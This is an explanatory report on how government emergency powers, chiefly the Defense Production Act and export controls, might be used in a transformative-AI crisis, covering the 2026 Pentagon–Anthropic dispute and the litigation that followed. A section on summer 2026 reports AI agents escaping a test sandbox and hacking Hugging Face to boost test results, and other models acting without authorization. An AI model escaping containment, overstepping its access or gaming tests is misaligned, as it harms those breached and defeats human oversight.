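# Government emergency powers and crisis decisions at the threshold of transformative AI

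## What the threshold is and how emergency powers work

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government do, in a declared or claimed emergency, what it normally may not do, such as closing a border or taking over a factory. Most states have several of these powers, which legislators usually wrote after a war, an epidemic or a financial panic to deal with similar events. Lawyers, officials and AI researchers now ask how the same powers would work in a crisis in which artificial intelligence comes close to changing the economy and the balance of power between states within months. A government would then have little time to write new law, so it would rely mostly on existing statutes and on bills and plans drafted beforehand. One such statute is the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

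### Transformative AI and the window

Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy, science and state power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nobody has an agreed test for when a system could do that. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, roughly described such a system as "better than humans at essentially everything" and thought it could be two years away, Semafor reported. His description covers what a system can do, but its effects on an economy might come years later, or come quickly in one field, such as cyberattack, and slowly in the rest.

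The window is the time a state has to act between a credible warning that transformative AI is near and its arrival. It may last only months, and its length depends partly on how fast the technology advances and partly on how soon officials believe the warning.

The case for a short window rests on AI doing AI research. Building a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, takes a great deal of programming, experiment and analysis, and AI models now do a growing share of it. If each model speeds up the work on its successor, the gaps between generations shrink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. The whole series then fits inside a year, however many generations it has. Real research would not run so smoothly, because chip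 supply, slow experiments and human decisions would hold it up somewhere, though where and how soon are disputed.

The best outside measurement covers a single company. METR, an AI-testing nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Human researchers still ran the process. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it seems at odds with the models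 improving only about twice as fast.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help other developers go faster.

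Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment, drew on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argued that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls the "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound.

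METR's better-known measure, the "time horizon", points the same way, though not for all kinds of work. It is the length of task, judged by how long people take, that a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. But METR also added work that no program can mark automatically, and the models did badly on it. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot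 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is also work that no program can mark automatically.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap invalidates the short forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Google use AI at work. The tasks that AI completed there were far shorter than the METR trend implies. At an 80% success rate, task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the well-known forecasts had projected. Naam used little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not published comparable detail. Yet the strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic and is mostly redacted, so it is hard to weigh against the OpenAI and Google data, which are the strongest evidence against acceleration. If Naam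 is right, the window may last years, long enough for ordinary legislation. Cotra's extrapolation would leave less time than many legislatures need for one contested bill. Nothing published by late 2026 rules out either, and a prudent government would have to plan for the shorter case without being sure of it.

Some of the people building these systems have asked for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He argued that the risk of disaster would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability, and they used that time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in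 democratic countries, then an effort to include governments such as China's. He did not call for a halt to training. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei, while President Trump refused and Beijing dismissed the idea.

Estimates of how much time would be enough differ. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. Anthropic also began its own trial, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026),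 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international deal. Both critics want a stop, which would require far more extensive legal powers from any government than the slower pace Amodei wants.

### What a government might want

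A government that believed the warning would first want information. Facts about the most advanced systems come mainly from the companies that build them, and some of the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were never on sale. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended regular government interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. In the paper's hypothetical crisis, AI first speeds up a company's research two or three times, and the next model speeds it up tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. METR's figure for Anthropic is not far below the first speed-up in that scenario, though it measures something slightly different.

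The government might next want to order a halt, which can take two forms. Officials can stop a company from offering a finished model to customers, as a US export order did with two models in June 2026. They can also stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. Wasil and colleagues describe a danger from a model that the company uses only internally, so an order against sales would not address it.

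A government can affect training more directly by controlling computing power. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers, which are easier to find than software and have owners who can be served with legal orders. The government could cut off a developer's computing power or claim it for its own project.

A government might also want developers to secure a model's weights, the numbers set by training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft or leak could badly undermine officials' planned response. This is a reason to act early, since an order to guard the weights does nothing about copies that others already have.

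Ownership would in principle give a government all of these, along with the power to decide what the company builds next. The government would also have to run a research organization whose staff can resign.

### How an emergency power is built

Emergency laws vary widely between countries, but most have the same parts: a trigger, someone who declares the emergency, a list of what the declaration permits, a time limit, a reviewer and a way to end it. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the US law on public health emergencies, is a clear example.

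The trigger is the condition, written down beforehand, that starts the procedure. For a US public health emergency, the condition is a disease or disorder that presents a public health emergency. This definition is nearly circular, so in practice the secretary of health and human services has to judge whether the condition is met. The secretary must consult health officials but doesn't need a vote in Congress. On January 31, 2020, about ten days after officials confirmed the first US case of Covid-19, Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency, which allowed his department to make grants, sign contracts and relax certain rules.

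The declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it without limit. Azar and his successor kept the Covid emergency going until May 2023. There is little review. The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours, and anyone harmed by a particular measure can sue, but the courts can take a long time. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, used an older provision of the same act to halt most evictions, and the Supreme Court did not finally block the policy until late August 2021. The emergency ends when the secretary declares it over or lets the 90 days run out. The department declared the opioid epidemic an emergency in October 2017 and was still renewing the declaration in 2025.

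Two of these parts, the trigger and the ending, look especially awkward for AI. Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the problem with triggers. It sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. A measured speedup of 1.9 times, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, will not settle the disagreement because the range includes 2. If people who don't dispute the data disagree about whether a written condition has been met, officials under pressure from companies and rival states will too. The ending is awkward because the knowledge of how to build a powerful model does not recede like floodwater, so an emergency that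 lasts until the danger has passed might last indefinitely.

A power that legislators write in advance and leave unused until a stated trigger occurs is a standby power, and much of the preparation people propose for AI takes that form. How such a power reads on paper matters less here than how it would perform in a few months, which is the reason for putting the same five questions to each case:

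1. How quickly does it act? The clock includes the time officials need to reach a decision, and the time before a company actually complies.
2. What does it reach? A power over exports may miss a model that a company uses only internally, and a power over domestic firms may miss foreign ones.
3. Who decides? It may be a president, a minister, a regulator or a legislature, and each knows different things and answers to different people.
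4. Who can stop it? Courts and legislatures can, at their own speed. So, sometimes, can the company, by refusing or by suing.
5. How would a government undo it? A paused training run can restart within days. Handing back a company after its researchers have left is another matter.

### The summer of 2026

The closest thing so far to a rehearsal began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that take actions on their own, in what OpenAI believed was a sealed environment. They found an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would improve their test results. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the break-in ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without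 knowing whose agents were responsible, OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of July 18, and the two companies first spoke around July 20. Hugging Face had by then called in the FBI. By July 23 the White House was monitoring the incident, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI later said the episode had lasted two months, most of that time unnoticed, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but it set the terms and confined them to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face. Other models also acted without authorization. In one of Anthropic's tests Claude got into the systems of three real companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute documented further unauthorized actions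 by both firms' models, as Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* notes. The summer's events barely tested the last four of the five questions, because the government mostly watched. On the first, speed, they were discouraging. At least a week passed before OpenAI understood what its models had done, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pointed out that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. Members of Congress responded with bills for independent oversight and a way to shut models down, and in September the White House obtained a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

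## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke an emergency power, the Defense Production Act (DPA), to make it supply Claude without two restrictions on military use. He never issued the order. The administration instead punished the company under procurement law, and two courts have since reached opposite results on that punishment. No judge has ruled on what the DPA lets the government require of an AI company, so arguments about it rest on the act's wording, a few old precedents and what officials did that week.

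### What the act lets a president do

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the military could get scarce materials ahead of civilian buyers. Unlike the public health law described earlier, its main powers need no declaration of emergency. The president, or an official acting for him, only has to judge that an action serves the "national defense". According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), the original definition of that term covered military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

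Presidents have used the act broadly. According to the Associated Press, they have invoked it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, to supply Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 and to speed up baby formula production in 2022. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the act has become an all-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy.

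Section 101 of Title I (50 U.S.C. 4511) contains the act's powers to compel companies. Officials most often use the power to give government orders priority. They do this through rated orders, which a company must accept and put ahead of its other work. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these a year, nearly all of them routine. Under the Commerce Department's rules, each order carries a delivery date and one of two ratings, DO or the more urgent DX. The supplier puts the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain. A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In a disaster, officials can cut that to as little as six hours.

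The grounds for refusing are in 15 C.F.R. 700.13. A company must turn down an order that it cannot fill by the date requested, and must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse:

- if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.

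These optional grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department, which runs the system, can take them away. A company can ask the department for an exception but has to comply while it waits. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

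Besides giving some contracts priority, Section 101 lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who receives them and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's rules allow three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, a directive requires it to do something or refrain from doing it, and an allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a given use. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and that the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect vaccines and test kits during the Covid pandemic.

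Title III covers loans, guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. President Trump used it on October 22, 2026, when he declared oil production and refining essential to national defense, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) adds that he waived some of the statute's requirements to speed up the spending. In an AI crisis, Title III could pay for secure data centers or testing laboratories, though most could not be finished within a window of months.

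Two other authorities in Title VII matter here. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take testimony. Section 708 lets competing companies make joint plans for national defense under government supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. A slowdown agreed among AI companies, like the one Amodei proposed in September, would raise antitrust problems, and section 708 is an obvious candidate for solving them. But the process is slow, partly because the attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement on medical supplies that officials began to organize in the spring of 2020 took effect only that August.

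### The 2023 reporting duty

Joe Biden was the first president to apply the act to AI, and he used only its power to collect information. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

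The duty applied to training, so it would have covered models that a company used only internally. But implementation was slow for an emergency measure. The order gave the department 90 days to begin collecting reports, and the department did not propose a rule for regular quarterly reporting until September 2024.

Mehra argued that the duty was unlawful. The DPA lets a president collect information "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the act, whose purpose is to make sure the country has the goods it needs for defense. AI was not in short supply, and the order also cited worries such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. She pointed to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear link between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. She also thought judges might apply the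 major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast importance.

The best answer to Mehra is in the sentence she quotes from the act, which also lets a president gather information for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. A survey of who can train frontier models fits that description fairly well. Mehra also conceded that a narrower order, aimed at specific foreign threats, could be lawful. No court settled the matter, because Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president who wanted the reports again could sign a new order in a day, and the administration's lawyers would probably do better to cite the risk of cyberattacks than discrimination.

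### The ultimatum

Congressional Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement overreach. Hegseth's threat in February 2026 went much further and grew out of a contract negotiation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a history of these events that both sides largely accept.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with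 what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts for AI services. According to Rozenshtein, the deadline for the change was 180 days. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts by email, and newspapers began reporting on the dispute.

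On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, other agencies and anyone who worked with them. He might instead use the DPA to declare the company essential and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as dangerous to the military and the second treated it as indispensable.

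On Thursday, February 26, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The same day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted a final deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday and mentioned only termination and the supply chain label. AP took this as a sign that officials were backing away from the DPA.

On Friday, February 27, at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He did not sign the formal supply chain determination until March 3, and the department notified Anthropic on March 4. During those days, Pentagon officials were still pursuing a contract with the company and told it that "we are very close here".

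The government spent three days on the threat, and Anthropic did not give way. The threat may have worked better on other leading developers. Rozenshtein reported that they had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A federal district court in California heard the challenges to the label issued under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other label was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

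In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26. She observed that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her injunction did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from moving to another supplier (Lin, 2026). She delayed the order's effect by seven days so that the government could appeal, which it did on April 2 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

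The judges in Washington took the opposite approach to the same emergency, refusing on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA label while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the ultimatum.

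Final rulings came in late summer and split the same way. On August 27 Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252. She counted the DPA threat against the government, reasoning that a department that had just proposed to treat the company as essential to national security could hardly have believed it was a saboteur. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

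On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA label by two votes to one. The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that FASCSA requires no malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read a malice requirement into FASCSA as well.

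The courts disagreed about the facts on the speech question. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the label to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent and warns that the decision invites the government to be more aggressive with contractors it dislikes.

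On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one label, but the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts under the other.

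### An existing product or a new one

None of this settled what would have happened if Hegseth had issued a DPA order. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein wrote that the outcome would depend on what the order demanded. He argued that removing the usage restrictions from the contract could count as selling an existing product on new terms. Retraining Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would look more like making a new product, and the act does not clearly allow a president to order that.

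Even the milder demand is open to dispute. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, so it does not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities would stay the same. Evidence from the California case supports the government on this point, because the restrictions in the Pentagon's version were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used the model. If removing a restriction changes nothing in the software, it is hard to call the result a new product.

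A demand that Anthropic retrain its model is harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA. But Anthropic could also argue on free speech grounds that choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision and that the state cannot compel the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not resolved that argument.

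The allocation power gives the government the most room to act but has the least precedent. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used it since the Korean War. He described its wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He also noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally make. Baker disagreed, writing that if Congress had wanted such a power, the law ought to state it clearly.

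The government's best reply is that Congress did use very broad language. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and dropping two clauses from a contract is such a condition. The DPA is also explicitly a law for directing the economy, unlike the statutes judges usually have in mind when they say Congress did not authorize a vast power. To justify ordering retraining, the government could point to the act's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology. It could also cite a precedent of sorts from March 2020, when Trump used Title I to direct General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators. But the company had already arranged to build them with a ventilator manufacturer and did not fight the order in court, so the episode is weak evidence of what a judge would allow against an unwilling firm.

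Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side was sure to win a dispute over the contractual demand, which seems right. The government would have had a respectable case for demanding an unrestricted contract but a poor one for demanding a retrained model. Joel Dodge of Vanderbilt University told AP that nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

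### Reserving 30% of a lab's computing power

A government worried about transformative AI might want something quite different than Hegseth did. For example, officials who learn of an alarming internal model might order its developer to reserve 30% of its computing power for government safety tests for 90 days.

The natural tool is a set-aside under the allocation clause of section 101. Many developers could refuse an ordinary rated order, because they do not sell raw computing power and the rules let a company refuse to supply a service it does not perform. The Commerce secretary would issue the set-aside order after a department with a defense role certified the testing as a national defense program. The easiest justification would be protecting power grids and banks from AI-driven cyberattacks.

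In an invented example, the lab has 100,000 chips, so the order takes 30,000. At $2 per chip per hour, the government owes about $130 million for the 90 days. The lab had planned to train a model on 80,000 chips for 90 days. Training on all 70,000 remaining chips would take about 103 days. If 20,000 of those had to keep serving customers, training on the other 50,000 would take 144 days. The order therefore delays the next model by roughly two weeks to two months.

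The company could argue that safety tests do not belong under "national defense", though a cyberattack rationale would make that difficult. It could also argue that the order violates the Commerce Department's own policy, which is to allocate only when priority orders cannot meet the need, to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and not to make any one firm give up a disproportionate share of its market. If the order targeted a single lab, the company could ask why its rivals kept their chips. If the lab had recently criticized the administration, it could also bring a retaliation claim based on Lin's ruling. Compensation is a weaker ground, because it would bring the company money later and would not free the chips.

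The lab's lawyers would probably advise it to comply under protest and go straight to court, as Bullock suggested Anthropic should in February. Rozenshtein notes that a judge can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. The Anthropic dispute is the best guide to the later steps, though it is a single case under other statutes. The company sued 10 days after the announcements of February 27, and Lin blocked them 17 days after that. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a suspension. The final rulings came 171 days after the suit in California and 200 days after it in Washington. At that pace, a lab that failed to get a restraining order would wait roughly two and a half to four weeks for its next chance and about six months for a final ruling. The tests would be over by then. But a lab that won at the first hearing could have its chips back before the testers had got much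 done.

To test the model, officials would need its weights and people who know how to run it, as well as chips. The priority clause excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to make researchers stay. A lawful order could still yield almost nothing if the company handed over hardware and little else.

Officials might therefore send a rated order to a developer's cloud provider instead. Many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which would have few grounds to refuse such an order because selling computing power is their ordinary business. Section 707 of the act also protects companies from liability for contracts they break in order to comply. The developer would lose capacity without receiving an order itself. This looks like the fastest lawful way to take computing power from a developer that does not own its data centers, although the developer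 could still sue.

### Whether the act could halt training

Congress wrote the DPA to get things made, but officials have also used laws of this kind to stop production. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most US gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation. In 1950, under the new DPA, the government banned the construction of places of amusement to save building materials. Under the Energy Department's current rules, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), an AI-assisted news item, reports that the Interior Department adopted those rules, with revisions, in December.

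In the gold mine and construction cases, however, officials stopped one activity to free something scarce for another. Banning a training run because the finished model would be dangerous frees nothing the military lacks. Mehra would presumably find such a ban even further from the act's purpose than a reporting duty, which she already thought worked against US defense by slowing AI companies down. A judge who followed *Reich* would ask how the ban related to supply, and the government might not have a good answer.

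The obvious way around this is to reserve all of a lab's computing power for safety testing, which would stop training as a side effect. Advanced chips are scarce, and safety testing can be a defense program. But the order would be vulnerable to a charge of pretext. In the Anthropic case, Lin compared the government's official reasons with what its officials had said and posted at the time, and ruled against it largely because they did not match. If an administration announced that it was halting a dangerous model and then told a court that it merely needed the chips, the lab could make the same argument. The D.C. Circuit's majority was far more deferential, so the outcome would depend heavily on which judges heard the case and whether the country was at war.

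Even a successful order would cover only the chips it listed. The developer could rent others, possibly abroad, and its existing models would keep running wherever it had copies. Over a period of months, the DPA looks useful for finding out what a lab is doing and taking some of its computing power, but unreliable for making the lab stop.

### When the powers run out

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. When Hegseth made his threat, the temporary provisions were due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that also extended "various expiring programs and authorities" until December 11 (Mondaq, 2026). Mondaq's summary mentions a fee on chemical manufacturers but not the DPA. However, on October 22 Trump invoked section 303, one of the provisions that would have lapsed, so his administration evidently believed the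 act was still in force. The temporary provisions therefore most likely expire on December 11, 2026.

The act's future after that date depends on a crowded session of Congress. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts a large year-end package, another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027, or a mix of both. Legislators may rewrite the act when they take it up, and Hegseth's ultimatum has given them a reason to specify whether it covers AI models.

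Section 708, on joint plans among competitors, and section 707, which protects companies that obey an order, are permanent. So are section 721, which lets the president block foreign takeovers of US firms, and section 104, which forbids using the act to control wages or prices without the consent of Congress. If the rest lapsed, the government could still supervise a voluntary slowdown among AI companies, but it could not use the act to compel any of them to do anything. Mehra recounts that Congress let the act lapse in September 1990, weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and that during the Gulf War President George H. W. Bush used an executive order that imitated parts of it.

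## The export order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

In February the Pentagon threatened to use an emergency power against Anthropic but never did. Less than four months later the Commerce Department used an ordinary trade law against the company with almost no warning, and within hours two of the world's most capable AI models were offline for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

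### From voluntary vetting to a shutdown

The background is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order in which President Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order, signed on June 2, asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for checking advanced models before release. S&P Global (2026) reported that developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)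 notes that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday, June 9, when officials still had 53 days to finish their tests. Both are the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, Anthropic was relying on Fable's safeguards to keep the public from using the same abilities in cyberattacks.

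Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around them. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration on Thursday, June 11. The next day officials and the company had a series of phone calls, which the two sides describe differently. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked for Fable to be taken down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts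 could be partly true, since Anthropic could have offered to fix the model while declining to withdraw it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. That evening the company disabled both models for all users but kept its older models available.

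### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15, and talks continued daily. The company's engineers trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline, but the department has not published its own assessment.

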